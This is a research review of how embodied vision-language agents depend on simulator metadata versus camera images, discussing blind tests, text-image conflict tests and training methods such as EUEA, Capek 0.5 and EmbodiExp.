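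The formula also applies to the two text channels of the ALFWorld model that Chen and Chen tested, where it gives −42.5 points. Blanking out the descriptions lowered that model's performance by 17 points when the action list was accurate, but by 60 points when the list contained false actions. A researcher who had removed only the descriptions would have greatly underestimated how much the model could get from them.

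The third test gives the agent both sources but makes them contradict each other. For example, the metadata could give `isOpen: True` for a fridge that is visibly closed. An agent that follows the metadata would try to put the apple straight in, while an agent that follows the image would open the door first. Researchers then count how often the agent follows each source and how often it follows neither. This directly tests whether the agent uses the metadata. It also keeps the input in its usual format, whereas removing a source may leave a gap that the agent has never encountered.

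Several experiments have compared *B* with *I* for one kind of metadata at a time. VisGym and VIGIL did this for messages about actions, and the Embodied First Exam did it for exact object state.

### EmbodiedBench without images

Yang and colleagues ran a blind test in all four of EmbodiedBench's environments. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

| Environment | *B*: images and text | *M*: text only | *B* − *M* | *I* and *N* |
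|---|---|---|---|---|
| EB-ALFRED (household tasks) | 56.3% | 58.0% | −1.7 | Not measured |
| EB-Habitat (household tasks) | 59.0% | 56.0% | 3.0 | Not measured |
| EB-Navigation | 57.7% | 17.4% | 40.3 | Not measured |
| EB-Manipulation | 28.9% | 16.2% | 12.7 | Not measured |

In the two household environments, the differences amount to five and nine tasks out of 300, which could easily be chance. GPT-4o-mini did better without images in EB-ALFRED, with 31.3% instead of 24.0%. But without images, GPT-4o lost more than two-thirds of its successes in navigation, so it can clearly use images when they help with the task. An agent's reliance on its camera therefore depends on the model, the interface and the task, and a blind test in one environment is weak evidence of how much the same model relies on images in another.

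The differences between the environments fit what each one provides as text. In EB-ALFRED, the agent can send "find an Apple" without having seen one. In EB-Navigation, it learns whether its moves were valid but receives no positions, so without images it has to wander. On the 60 navigation tasks where the target started out of view, GPT-4o succeeded 55% of the time with images and never without them. In EB-Manipulation, the text still lists the coordinates of every numbered object, but an agent without the image has to guess which number is the star.

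Results varied more across task types than the averages suggest. On EB-Habitat's longest tasks, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 64% to 36% without images, or 14 fewer tasks out of 50. Gains on other types of task only partly offset this. In EB-ALFRED, by contrast, GPT-4o did slightly better without images even on instructions that identify objects by colour or shape (52% against 46%). One of these instructions is to put a knife in a blue container on the black table in the corner. An agent that sees neither colour can still succeed if it chooses the right container and table from the menu by chance.

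Yang and colleagues conclude that the household tasks depend more on text than on images. The blind test supports this, but it doesn't show which text the model depended on. When the researchers removed the worked examples from the prompt, success on EB-ALFRED's basic tasks fell to around 40%, from 64% for GPT-4o and 72% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples are text but not metadata, because they show the model what a good plan looks like and contain no facts about the room it is in. Without *N*, we can't tell how much of the 58.0% came from metadata and how much from examples and general knowledge.

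The missing *I* matters even more for metadata reliance. Yang and colleagues came closest to measuring it when they removed the environment's feedback from the 50 basic tasks in EB-ALFRED. GPT-4o completed five fewer tasks (a drop of 10 percentage points) and Claude four fewer (8 points). They kept the action menu and the "find" command. In EB-Manipulation, they removed the detection boxes but kept the coordinates.

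*I* would be hard to fill in for EB-ALFRED, because the menu that reveals objects also lists the agent's available actions. Replacing "find" with motion commands would remove the metadata, but the agent would then also have to steer, so a lower score could reflect poor steering. A cleaner experiment would keep every command and use an object detector on the camera image to determine which objects the agent could name and reach. The test of BUTLER in ALFWorld did something similar, but it also changed how the agent moved.

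### AsgardBench

Tupini and colleagues built AsgardBench, released in March 2026, partly in response to results like these. They note that agents without images had matched or outperformed agents with images in ALFWorld and EmbodiedBench, and that detailed error messages can make looking unnecessary. They therefore designed tasks in which the same instruction requires different actions depending on what the agent sees.

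In one task, the agent has to drink coffee from a mug, then wash the mug and put it away. The mug may start clean or dirty, and empty or full of coffee. If it is dirty, the agent has to wash it before using the coffee machine. If the sink is full of other things, the agent has to clear it first. At each turn, the model plans the whole remaining task, but the harness carries out only the first action. The model then receives images from before and after the action and can revise the plan. The benchmark has 108 such tasks of 12 types.

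Tupini and colleagues varied the images and the feedback separately. Simple feedback reports only whether each action succeeded. Detailed feedback also gives a reason for a failure, for example that a mug must be in the sink before the agent can clean it. The table shows median success rates as percentages.

| Model | Images, no feedback | Images, simple | Images, detailed | Text, no feedback | Text, simple | Text, detailed |
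|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 76.5 | – | – | 36.1 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 72.5 | – | – | 35.2 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 71.3 | – | – | 25.0 | – |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 55.2 | 68.8 | 66.4 | 14.2 | 21.9 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 26.9 | 32.4 | 35.2 | 8.3 | 13.9 | 38.3 |
| GLM-4.6V | 23.1 | 30.6 | 36.1 | 2.8 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| GPT-4o | 21.3 | 23.4 | 41.2 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 7.4 or less | 7.4 | 11.8 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 16.9 |
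| Llama-4 Maverick | 7.2 | 5.8 | 11.1 | 4.6 | 6.7 | 9.5 |

The exact figure for Mistral-Large-3 with images and no feedback is 7.2%.

With simple feedback, GPT-4o succeeded in 23.4% of AsgardBench's tasks with images and 4.2% without. This differs sharply from its results in EB-ALFRED, which runs on the same simulator and has a similar "find" command. The two weakest models on AsgardBench did no better with images under simple feedback, perhaps because they failed most tasks for other reasons.

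The feedback columns show that a blind test's result can depend on the text the agent still receives. With no feedback, Qwen3-VL did 19 percentage points better when it had images than when it didn't. With detailed feedback, it did 3 points worse when it had them. A blind test run only with detailed feedback would have suggested that Qwen3-VL gained nothing from images.

If detailed feedback counts as the metadata and no feedback as its absence, the interaction is −22 points for Qwen3-VL and −16 for Kimi-K2.5. For these models, error messages partly substituted for images. The interaction is +11 for GPT-4o, because detailed messages helped it more when it also had images, and close to zero for GLM-4.6V. Tupini and colleagues write that detailed feedback raised the performance of every model, but when Kimi-K2.5 had images, it scored 2.4 points lower with detailed feedback than with simple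 feedback. That difference amounts to fewer than three tasks, and scores varied between runs even at the models' least random setting.

The text-only runs still included metadata, because the prompt listed the objects in the scene and `FIND` located them. These runs therefore don't provide the last rate in the two-by-two table, *N*, either. The metadata may help explain how Claude Opus 4.5 completed 36.1% of the tasks without images. An agent can also wash every dish in case it is dirty, although the extra steps risk exceeding the step limit.

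Even the images included some information from the simulator's record. AI2-THOR draws a held object floating at the bottom of the view, where it can look as if it is lying on a table, so Tupini and colleagues used that record to draw a translucent hand over the image whenever the agent held something. Without the hand, all six models tested did worse, and GLM-4.6V's success rate fell from 30.6% to 15.7%. A real robot, however, could get the same information from its gripper.

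### Success and failure when a camera view is missing

Researchers were testing agents without vision before VLM agents existed. In 2019, Hu and colleagues found that navigation agents with access only to the possible routes did better in unfamiliar buildings than agents that also had visual features. The simulator supplied those routes, so metadata may have contributed to this result. But robot policies that receive no metadata can also do well with part of their vision missing.

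LIBERO is a set of simulated robot-arm tasks used to test vision-language-action (VLA) models, which convert images and an instruction directly into robot movements. In *Let It Be Simple*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with a small VLA policy that received a scene image, a wrist-camera image, the instruction and the robot's own state. They removed one input at a time and ran 500 episodes in each of four LIBERO suites.

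| Input removed | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 99.6% | 96.8% | 85.2% |
| "Image" | 82.2% | 96.0% | 85.4% | 31.8% |
| Wrist camera | 92.2% | 96.4% | 88.0% | 53.2% |
| Instruction | 82.0% | 97.2% | 8.8% | 55.2% |
| Robot state | 33.8% | 18.2% | 44.0% | 2.0% |

The paper doesn't specify whether "no image" also removed the wrist camera. The separate row for the wrist camera suggests that only the scene view was removed, in which case the policy still received wrist images. Either way, it succeeded in 96.0% of episodes in the Object suite without its main view of the table.

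Chen and colleagues attribute this to the suite's fixed layouts. Only the target object changes between tasks, so the policy can do them without the image, using the robot's state and the task context. If the target is always in the same place, a policy can learn the movement that leads there. The Long suite, which requires longer action sequences, was much harder without the image.

Chen and colleagues found further support for this explanation when they ran a larger version of the policy, with all its inputs intact, on LIBERO-Pro, which alters the standard tasks. This version had scored between 95.6% and 100% on the four original suites, but it averaged 2.6% when LIBERO-Pro swapped the positions of objects. A policy that located objects by sight should have done much better. So even with working cameras, a policy can score highly by memorising the layout.

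Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) report what looks like the opposite result in *Blackout vs. Freeze*. They tested two larger VLA models, π0.5 and GR00T, on the Spatial suite and hid the objects from one camera at a time, leaving them physically in place and visible to the other camera. Without joint readings, the models succeeded in about 95% of episodes under normal conditions. Hiding the objects from the scene camera reduced this to between 36.0% and 57.3%, and hiding them from the wrist camera to between 0% and 2.7%. Joint readings did not improve success when the objects were hidden from the wrist camera.

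The scene camera still contained information about the objects, but the models made little use of it. This resembles reliance on metadata, except that the models relied on the wrist camera instead. In the other study, by contrast, the small policy succeeded in 92.2% of Spatial episodes without a wrist camera. The two studies used different models, and the first removed the objects from the wrist camera's view rather than removing the camera, which left a misleading image of a gripper above an empty table.

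The result of such a test also depends on how the agent was trained. Chen and colleagues appear to have trained a separate policy for each condition, whereas Suh and colleagues hid the objects from models that had always seen them. Suh and colleagues also tested how much of the loss in such cases comes from unfamiliar input. With the scene camera blacked out, π0.5 succeeded in 22.0% of episodes, but in 94.7% after training in which 20% of the samples had a black image. In another experiment, they left the model unchanged and replaced its internal encoding of the black image with the average encoding of normal training images. Success rose from 22.7% to 64.7%, although the average contained no information about the current scene.

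The remaining inputs were sufficient for nearly every episode, so most of the original loss under blackout came from the model's inability to handle a black image. The same could happen in a test that removes metadata. If an agent has always received an object list, deleting the list may confuse it even when it could find the objects by sight. The drop in its success rate would show that the trained agent relies on the list, but not that a similar agent could never do without it. Testing the stronger claim would require training a comparable agent without the list.

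### When text and image disagree

In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues (2026) ran a conflict test with eight VLMs. Each agent controlled a body in a simulated room with several coloured cubes and had to go to the cube that matched the body's colour. The agent could not see its body directly, but the room had an unlabelled mirror. In a second condition the researchers removed the mirror, and in a third they kept it but added a false statement about the body's colour to the text. The table shows how often the agents chose the right cube.

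| Model | Mirror | No mirror | Mirror and false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% | 52% | 14% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 71% | 14% | 43% |
| Gemma4 26B | 57% | 10% | 29% |
| Gemma4 31B | 57% | 5% | 33% |
| GPT 5.1 | 52% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 38% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43% | 10% | 33% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 10% | 0% | 24% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best model with an honest prompt and the worst with a false one. The mirror was in its view in every episode with the false statement, so it didn't fail for lack of evidence. It correctly named its body's colour at some point in every episode with the mirror alone, but in only 29% of episodes with the false statement. GPT 5.1 chose the right cube equally often with and without the false statement.

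The standard errors suggest about 21 episodes per condition, so differences of 10 or 15 percentage points may be due to chance. Claude's fall from 91% to 14% is far too large to be. Claude also did worse with the mirror and the false statement than with no mirror at all, which suggests that the statement led it towards a wrong answer. However, Ziliotto and colleagues report how often agents chose the right cube, and a wrong cube doesn't always match the false statement. The share of choices that did match it would measure more directly how often agents followed the text.

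Some errors had another cause. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the right colour at least once in 95% of the episodes with a false statement, but chose the right cube in only 33%. It had evidently read the mirror at some point, then either changed its answer or failed to act on it. A conflict test that measured only the final choice would not detect this.

The false statement also differs from simulator metadata because it was a claim in the prompt, while metadata is a record that has usually been correct in the agent's experience. An agent that trusts metadata over a doubtful image may be making a sensible choice. If it follows false metadata in a conflict test, it clearly uses metadata, but it may still be able to read the image. Researchers would need to run the same scene without the metadata to check whether it can.

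Suh and colleagues' camera-fault study created another kind of conflict by freezing the scene camera, so the model kept receiving an old picture while its joint readings and wrist camera continued to update. The picture could show the arm in its old place after the readings showed that it had moved. Across three suites, π0.5 succeeded in 28.9% of episodes with a black scene image and GR00T in 51.6%, but neither reached 10% with a frozen one. On the Spatial suite, joint readings added 11 and 12 points to the two models' success under blackout, but only 1 and 7 points under freezing. The models apparently kept acting on the old picture even though other inputs contradicted it, so an agent can rely too much on an image as well as on text.

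A conflict test also needs a control, since an agent may fail a task with contradictory information simply because the task is hard. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) includes robot tasks in which no sequence of actions can satisfy both the instruction's assumptions and the facts and constraints of the scene. It pairs each one with a control that has the same underlying task and starting state but no contradiction. A test of metadata could use similar pairs, with a correct object record in one version and a single false value in the other.

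### Whether success with metadata counts as understanding

AsgardBench gives a reason not to treat success with metadata as evidence of perception. To make sure that every task had a solution, Tupini and colleagues ran a fixed program with perfect knowledge of the scene and kept only the tasks it completed. The program therefore solves 100% of the benchmark, more than any VLM, without processing images. ALFRED's planner also works from the full state. Because a program can solve these tasks from the simulator's record alone, an agent given the same record may also solve them without using images.

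The blind test gives a rough measure of how weakly success on a task indicates that an agent had images. Suppose someone knows only that GPT-4o completed one randomly chosen task, and wants to know whether it had images. By Bayes' rule, the success multiplies the odds that it had them by *B*/*M*, which is higher when the agent fails more often without images. In EB-ALFRED, this factor is 56.3/58.0, or 0.97, so the success is almost no evidence either way. The factor is 3.3 in EB-Navigation and 5.6 in AsgardBench with simple feedback.

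Defenders of such benchmarks can reply that planning from a correct description is also a form of understanding. Someone who hears over the phone that the mug is dirty and the sink is full can work out what to do first, and this takes knowledge of mugs and sinks. Programmers wrote the rules in AsgardBench's checking program specifically for its tasks, whereas a VLM has to use its own knowledge to follow an instruction that nobody programmed it to carry out. Environmental understanding, as defined at the start, includes predicting what actions will do, and an agent can show this with text as well as images.

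This reply is sound for tasks that require planning, but an agent with metadata can sometimes succeed without planning. Chen and Chen's simple script for ALFWorld, for example, checked the action list for the target. A description can also reduce the reasoning an agent has to do. A record that lists whether each mug is dirty already identifies dirtiness as relevant, whereas an agent with a camera has to notice the stain among everything else in the picture. In an extreme case, *RoboAgent* ran its planner on one text benchmark by removing the step that describes the scene and making the step that looks for an object always report that it had found the target.

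The symbolic planner is weaker evidence than it may seem that these agents don't understand their surroundings. It shows that a task can be solved without sight, but not how a particular VLM solves it. GPT-4o gained nothing from images in EB-ALFRED but a great deal in EB-Navigation, so a model that does just as well without images in one test may still be able to see. A correct plan for an unfamiliar instruction is also evidence that an agent knows something about what actions do.

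This knowledge is only part of environmental understanding, which also includes identifying objects and judging from observations whether a goal is met. A score obtained with metadata depends on someone else having described the scene correctly, so it cannot be used to predict what the agent will do when it has to describe the scene itself. *I* would show this, but it is the one rate EmbodiedBench did not measure.

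## Training an agent to read the scene itself

An agent that depends on metadata because it reads images poorly can be trained to make the judgements that the metadata would otherwise supply. Bang and colleagues did this in April 2026 with the Environmental Understanding Embodied Agent (EUEA). They fine-tuned InternVL3-8B, an open-weight VLM with 8 billion parameters, to choose actions and also to name objects, predict what actions will do and judge whether a goal is met. The correct answers used in training come from the simulator's records and the expert demonstrations, so much of the metadata moves from the agent's input to its training data.

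### Four skills in one model

EUEA has four skills, each with two or three parts. A single model performs all of them, and the prompt determines which one. A subgoal is one stage of a task, such as putting a cup under the coffee maker.

| Skill | Part | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object perception | Recognition | Current image | Names of the visible objects |
| | Detection | Image, subgoal, action, object name | A box around the object |
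| Task planning | Subgoal planning | Main goal, subgoals achieved so far, images | The next subgoal and the actions it needs |
| | Next action | Recent images and actions, position, visible objects, subgoal | An action and an object |
| Action understanding | Success prediction | Image before the action, action, object, box | "Yes" or "No" |
| | Future captioning | The same | A description of the expected change |
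| | Action grounding | Images before and after the action | The action, object and box, or a report of failure |
| Goal recognition | Subgoal | Subgoal, actions taken, images | "Yes" or "No" |
| | Main goal | Main goal, achieved subgoals, successful actions, images | "Yes" or "No" |

Most of these parts correspond to a kind of metadata. Recognition can replace an object list, detection can replace a mask, action grounding can replace `lastActionSuccess`, and goal recognition can replace the simulator's success check.

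Bang and colleagues froze the vision encoder, the part of the model that turns pixels into features, and trained only the parts that process these features. Any improvement in perception therefore comes from better use of visual information the encoder could already extract.

### Failed actions from random exploration

The demonstrations from ALFRED's planner are mostly successful actions, so a model can't learn from them what a failed action looks like. To collect failures, Bang and colleagues had an older VLM, InternVL2.5-8B, explore each of ALFRED's training rooms for up to 200 steps, in five rounds of ten movements followed by thirty movements or interactions. A location module steered it towards places it hadn't visited, and after a failed action it was prompted to try a different one. At each step, the program stored the image, the visible objects, the action and whether it had worked.

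The exploration produced about 241,000 failed actions. The imbalance was greatest for slicing, with 34,186 failed attempts and only 297 successes, even counting the demonstrations. Bang and colleagues capped the most common action types at roughly 10,000 examples each. The final training set has 382,065 examples, and 57% of them concern action understanding.

For comparison, they trained a behaviour-cloning baseline on only three parts: detection, next action and subgoal recognition. In a test of individual skills, the baseline chose the next action correctly 98.5% of the time, slightly more often than EUEA (98.2%). But it correctly predicted whether an action would succeed only 63.3% of the time, compared with 96.8% for EUEA. About two-thirds of the test actions succeed, so always answering "Yes" would score about as well as the baseline.

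The difference in action grounding was even larger. EUEA identified the action from two images in 89.1% of cases, the baseline in 9.3%, and the original InternVL3-8B in 48.3%. Training the model to copy expert actions seems to have made it worse at recognising their effects, though some of the drop may be due to an unfamiliar answer format.

### Recovering from a failed action

When EUEA has to handle an object, it chooses an action and an object, draws a box around the object, and sends all three to the simulator. If the next image is the same as the previous one, the program treats the action as failed and starts a recovery step. The model then samples ten alternatives, and the program scores each one that differs from the failed action:

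*s*ᵢ = −log *π*(*a*ᵢ, *o*ᵢ | *I*, *m*)

Here *π* is the probability that the model assigns to action *a*ᵢ with object *o*ᵢ, given the instruction *I* and its recent memory *m*. The agent carries out the alternative with the lowest score, which is the most probable one. Suppose it has failed to put a cloth into a closed cabinet. If the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to opening the cabinet and 0.2 to putting the cloth on the counter, the scores are 0.51 and 1.61, so the agent opens the cabinet. If all ten samples repeat the failed action, the agent keeps the action and samples new boxes, in case it aimed at the wrong place.

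The score measures the likelihood the model assigns to an action as the next step, not the action's chance of working. EUEA is trained to predict whether an action will succeed, but the recovery step doesn't use this skill.

The failure test needs no metadata, but it depends on the simulator drawing an identical image when nothing has happened. A real camera's image changes slightly with noise and light, so a robot would need a more tolerant comparison. The test also misses actions that change the scene in the wrong way, such as picking up the wrong mug. Still, it gives the agent a signal that other models have trouble extracting from images. In *UniETP* (2026), a set of household planning tasks, Qwen3.6-27B did clearly worse when it no longer received a yes-or-no message about each action.

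### Reinforcement learning on uncertain answers

After fine-tuning, the model still answered some questions correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. To make its answers more consistent, Bang and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question. Each answer *i* receives a reward *R*ᵢ, from which the method computes an advantage:

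*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean(*R*)) / std(*R*)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If six of eight answers to a yes-or-no question are right (reward 1) and two are wrong (reward −1), their advantages are 0.58 and −1.73. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Bang and colleagues therefore kept only about 10,000 of 858,000 questions, those on which the model's rewards varied most.

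Fixed rules determine the rewards:

- For a list of visible objects, the reward is the number of objects in both the model's list and the true list, divided by the number in either.
- For a box, it depends on the overlap with the true box, with extra weight for small objects.
- For the next action, it is 1 if the action and the object are both right, 0.5 if only one is, and −1 if neither is.
- For action grounding, the model loses 2 points if it reports success when nothing changed, or failure when something clearly did.

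These rules reward answers to separate questions, so the model never receives a reward for completing a whole task.

### Results on 429 household tasks

The main evaluation used 134 ALFRED tasks from ALFWorld's test set, plus versions with free-form instructions written by people, for a total of 429. EUEA and the behaviour-cloning baseline ran in the same set-up.

| Agent | Success rate | Tasks completed |
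|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 74.59% | 320 |
| Skill training | 83.45% | 358 |
| Skill training, with recovery | 85.78% | 368 |
| Skill training and reinforcement learning | 85.78% | 368 |
| Skill training and reinforcement learning, with recovery | 86.48% | 371 |

Skill training accounts for most of the improvement. With reinforcement learning, the gain over behaviour cloning is 11.19 percentage points (the paper's text gives 10.96, which doesn't match its table). The last three tasks are weak evidence that recovery still helps after reinforcement learning, especially because many of the 429 tasks differ only in wording.

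The gains also varied by type of task. Success at putting away two objects rose from 57% with behaviour cloning to 76% with skill training and 85% with reinforcement learning. On cooling tasks, behaviour cloning already reached 97%. Before reinforcement learning, recovery helped almost only with cleaning tasks, raising the number completed from 64 to 73 out of 98. Much of the benefit of recovery came from trying something else, since a single sampled alternative produced six of its ten additional successes.

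Bang and colleagues compared recovery with giving the agent feedback from the environment after a failure. After skill training, both methods reached 85.78%. After reinforcement learning, recovery added the three tasks, while feedback added none. After skill training with the weaker InternVL2.5-8B as the base model, the agent completed 360 tasks with recovery and 345 with feedback.

These results support the claim that an agent can recover without being told what went wrong. They are weaker evidence that error messages contain nothing useful, because EUEA trained on prompts without them and may never have learned to use them.

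### Which skills mattered

Bang and colleagues then retrained the model with one skill or part left out at a time. The agent doesn't directly use any of these when it carries out a task, so any loss in performance reflects what the model learned from practising them. The table shows this loss in percentage points for three base models, before reinforcement learning and without recovery.

| Removed from training | InternVL3-8B | InternVL2.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
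|---|---|---|---|
| All action understanding | 9.3 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| Action grounding only | 4.9 | 7.9 | 8.9 |
| Future captioning only | 1.9 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Subgoal planning | 2.8 | 24.5 | 3.7 |
| Main-goal recognition | 2.3 | 18.0 | 7.9 |

Without action understanding, the main model loses the entire benefit of skill training. Its success rate falls by 9.32 points to 74.13%, about the same as with behaviour cloning, even though it trained on more than twice as many examples as the baseline. So the benefit doesn't come simply from having more data.

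Results for the other two models don't support the conclusion that action understanding matters most. For both, removing action understanding lowered performance less than removing any other skill or part in the table, including action grounding, which is itself part of action understanding. This would be strange if each part made a stable contribution of its own. Training may vary a lot from run to run. InternVL2.5-8B, for example, fell from 79.02% to 49.18% when Bang and colleagues fine-tuned it on about three times as much data of the same kind. The ablations show that practice with all the skills together produced a better agent than behaviour cloning for each of the three models, but they don't reliably rank the skills.

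### Untrained models and a second simulator

Bang and colleagues also gave the skill test to general-purpose models from 2025. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on ALFRED.

| Model | Visible objects | Success prediction | Action grounding | Next action | Main goal met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 85.4 | 31.1 | 85.8 | 86.2 |
| o3 | 57.3 | 86.8 | 31.8 | 77.4 | 94.8 |
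| GPT-5 | 51.5 | 81.5 | 28.9 | 71.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 38.1 | 51.6 | 62.6 | 46.2 | 90.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 49.0 | 76.5 | 67.2 | 45.3 | 89.4 |
| InternVL3-8B, untrained | 33.7 | 68.8 | 48.3 | 4.4 | 71.8 |
| EUEA | 75.8 | 96.8 | 89.1 | 98.2 | 99.4 |

EUEA was trained on this simulator's conventions and answer formats, which gives it an advantage unrelated to visual understanding. The high scores for recognising the main goal may also overstate this ability, because the prompt for that question lists the subgoals achieved and the actions that succeeded. A model could often answer by comparing this list with the goal, without using the images.

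Newer models still misjudge their progress. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them in November 2026, including GPT-6.1-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 100 simulated tasks. The simulator sometimes disturbed the work, for example by making the agent drop an object. Late in an episode, all eight models overestimated how much of the task they had completed, by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. One agent dropped its bread and concluded from its empty hand that it had eaten the bread, although it was visible on the floor.

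The agents in this test received images and text records of the visible objects and their states. Better object recognition alone would therefore probably not prevent such errors, because the agents also have to compare what they see with what the task requires. *SCOPER* (2026), another test of how agents observe, judge and recover, suggests that the strongest general models still have much room to improve. GPT-6 Astra completed 35.6% of its tasks in one simulator and 49.0% in the other.

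To see whether EUEA's skills carry over to a different simulator, Bang and colleagues tested the ALFRED-trained model on LangR, which runs on Habitat and has more realistic images. The table shows its scores alongside those of the same model before training and after training on LangR. The box score measures overlap with the correct box, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

| Skill on LangR | Untrained | ALFRED training | LangR training |
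|---|---|---|---|
| Visible objects | 29.0 | 26.8 | 86.5 |
| Box around an object | 8.6 | 58.4 | 93.2 |
| Success prediction | 48.0 | 77.8 | 100.0 |
| Action grounding | 13.1 | 47.5 | 49.8 |
| Main goal met | 74.6 | 86.6 | 100.0 |
| Next action | 69.7 | 77.1 | 99.3 |

Action grounding transferred almost fully between the two simulators, locating objects and judging actions transferred partly, and naming the visible objects didn't transfer at all, perhaps because the simulators contain different objects and use different names. A model trained this way may therefore need new examples for each new set of objects, and the simulator labels these automatically.

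### What EUEA still receives

In the main evaluation, ALFRED's planner handles all navigation, so EUEA doesn't have to find anything. It also receives ALFRED's human-written subgoals, some of which give exact locations, such as "Open the second from the right cabinet door". EUEA learned to plan subgoals, but the evaluation doesn't test whether it can complete a task using subgoals it planned itself.

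The memory also includes the agent's position. The record starts at zero in each episode, so a robot could produce a similar record by tracking its own movements, though its estimate would drift. Past images matter less. When Bang and colleagues removed them from the input for choosing actions but kept the text, the agent completed 355 tasks instead of 358.

EUEA does not include a blind test. But the agent has to draw a box around each object it handles, so it would probably fail most tasks without the current image. EUEA's results are therefore good evidence that a VLM can learn to handle objects in view without identifiers or masks from the simulator.

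The guidance also means EUEA's 85.78% can't be compared directly with EMMA's 67.83%. EMMA works without subgoals, but the simulator fills in the details of its high-level commands. EUEA has to carry out each step and point to the objects itself, but it has an expert guide and a list of subgoals. EUEA also builds on a newer VLM. Even the behaviour-cloning baseline beats EMMA's score by almost 7 points in this set-up, so the new skills can't account for the whole difference.

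In one test in the supplement, the model had less guidance and chose its own destinations. It succeeded in 61.2% of 1,000 Habitat episodes in unfamiliar scenes, compared with 43.6% for behaviour cloning. However, the simulator teleports the agent to each destination it chooses, and the test excludes episodes that involve objects out of view.

### Learning to judge states and progress

*Capek 0.5* (Chen, Li et al., August 2026) takes a similar approach with a broader set of skills. It trains one copy of a VLM for each of four areas: spatial reasoning, events over time, locating the targets of actions, and checking the state of the world. It then combines the four copies into a single model.

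The training examples for checking states come from recordings of BEHAVIOR-1K's simulated household tasks. The model sees only images or video and has to say, for example, whether a door is open or what percentage of the task is complete. The simulator's records provide the correct answers. For an estimate *p̂* of the true progress *p*, the reward is

*r* = max(0, 1 − |*p̂* − *p*| / 25)

An estimate that is 10 points off earns 0.6, and one that is 25 or more points off earns nothing.

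The larger version, with 35 billion parameters, improved from 65.8% to 76.8% on the researchers' own test of physical states. On EmbodiedBench's household tasks, which it hadn't trained on, its success rate rose from 46.0% to 63.0% in EB-Habitat and from 50.7% to 55.3% in EB-ALFRED.

The gains were smaller on VIGIL, which has no search command and requires the agent to report the outcome itself. The agent reached the goal in 38.6% of episodes, up from 37.4%, and both reached it and reported this correctly in 32.2%, up from 28.8%. Most of the second gain came from tasks that involve clicking on a named object. On tasks that concern only an object's state, correct reports fell from 85.6% to 84.8%, so the training in checking states brought no visible benefit there. A missing warning about hasty reports does not explain this, because Chen and colleagues instruct the agent in VIGIL's prompt not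 to report success "from visual plausibility alone".

### Inferring the action from its effect

EUEA's action-grounding skill asks which action led from one image to the next. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, turned this question into a reward in September 2026. Their agent describes the scene in text before and after each action. The model then scores every possible action by how well it explains the change between the two descriptions. The reward for the action actually taken, *a*ₜ, is

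*r*ₜ = (*v*(*a*ₜ) − max *v*(*a*)) / (*S*max − *S*min)

where *v* is the score, the maximum covers all other actions, and *S*max and *S*min are the limits of the scoring scale. If the agent pushes a box against a wall and nothing moves, "push" explains the result poorly and earns little. This reward doesn't require a label from the simulator.

With Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the base model, the average success rate across puzzles, indoor navigation and robot-arm tasks was 76%, compared with 56% for an earlier method that only predicts what will happen next. When training also used more detailed rewards, the rates rose to 81% and 71%.

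The method worked only if the model couldn't look up the answer. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the agent succeeded in 58% of cases when the scoring prompt hid its earlier actions and 39% when it showed them, compared with 41% for the earlier method. When the model could see the actions, it could copy the answer from its history instead of working it out from the change in the scene. Metadata in a training prompt could undermine visual training in the same way.

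### Stored experience instead of new training

An agent can also learn from its failures without any change to the model. *EmbodiExp* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) built a collection of notes from an agent's earlier attempts. Each note describes a subgoal, a strategy, when to use that strategy, and the outcome the agent must verify before moving on. Failed attempts contribute too, because they may contain successful stages or show what to avoid.

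On EmbodiedBench, Gu and colleagues used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is also the base model for the larger version of Capek 0.5. The next table shows success rates before and after each method. The VIGIL column shows how often the agent reached the goal.

| Method | EB-Habitat | EB-ALFRED | VIGIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Capek 0.5* (new training) | 46.0% → 63.0% | 50.7% → 55.3% | 37.4% → 38.6% |
| *EmbodiExp* (stored notes) | 50.0% → 68.0% | 54.7% → 68.3% | 31.6% → 40.8% |

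The notes seem to have helped at least as much as the training, but the comparison favours the notes. They came from other tasks in the same benchmarks, while Capek 0.5 used no data from either. On VIGIL, Gu and colleagues also used a different base model and only two of the eight task types.

The notes don't necessarily improve perception either, since the agent can use the environment's messages to check an outcome. In EB-Habitat, adding only the outcome check to a basic version of the method lowered success from 58.3% to 56.7%. Adding only a check on whether a note applied raised it to 64.3%, and adding both checks raised it to 68.0%. Without the failed attempts, the full method reached 62.7%, so failures were useful here, as EUEA's random exploration would suggest.

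### Recovery training and visual rewards

EUEA's recovery step has no separate training. *Replan for Error Recovery* (2026) trains a 2-billion-parameter VLM specifically to recover from mistakes, rewarding it after each turn based on the verified outcome of its action. This improved both task completion and recovery. However, the training used a single simulator and a checker designed for pick-and-place tasks, so what the agent learned still depended on privileged information.

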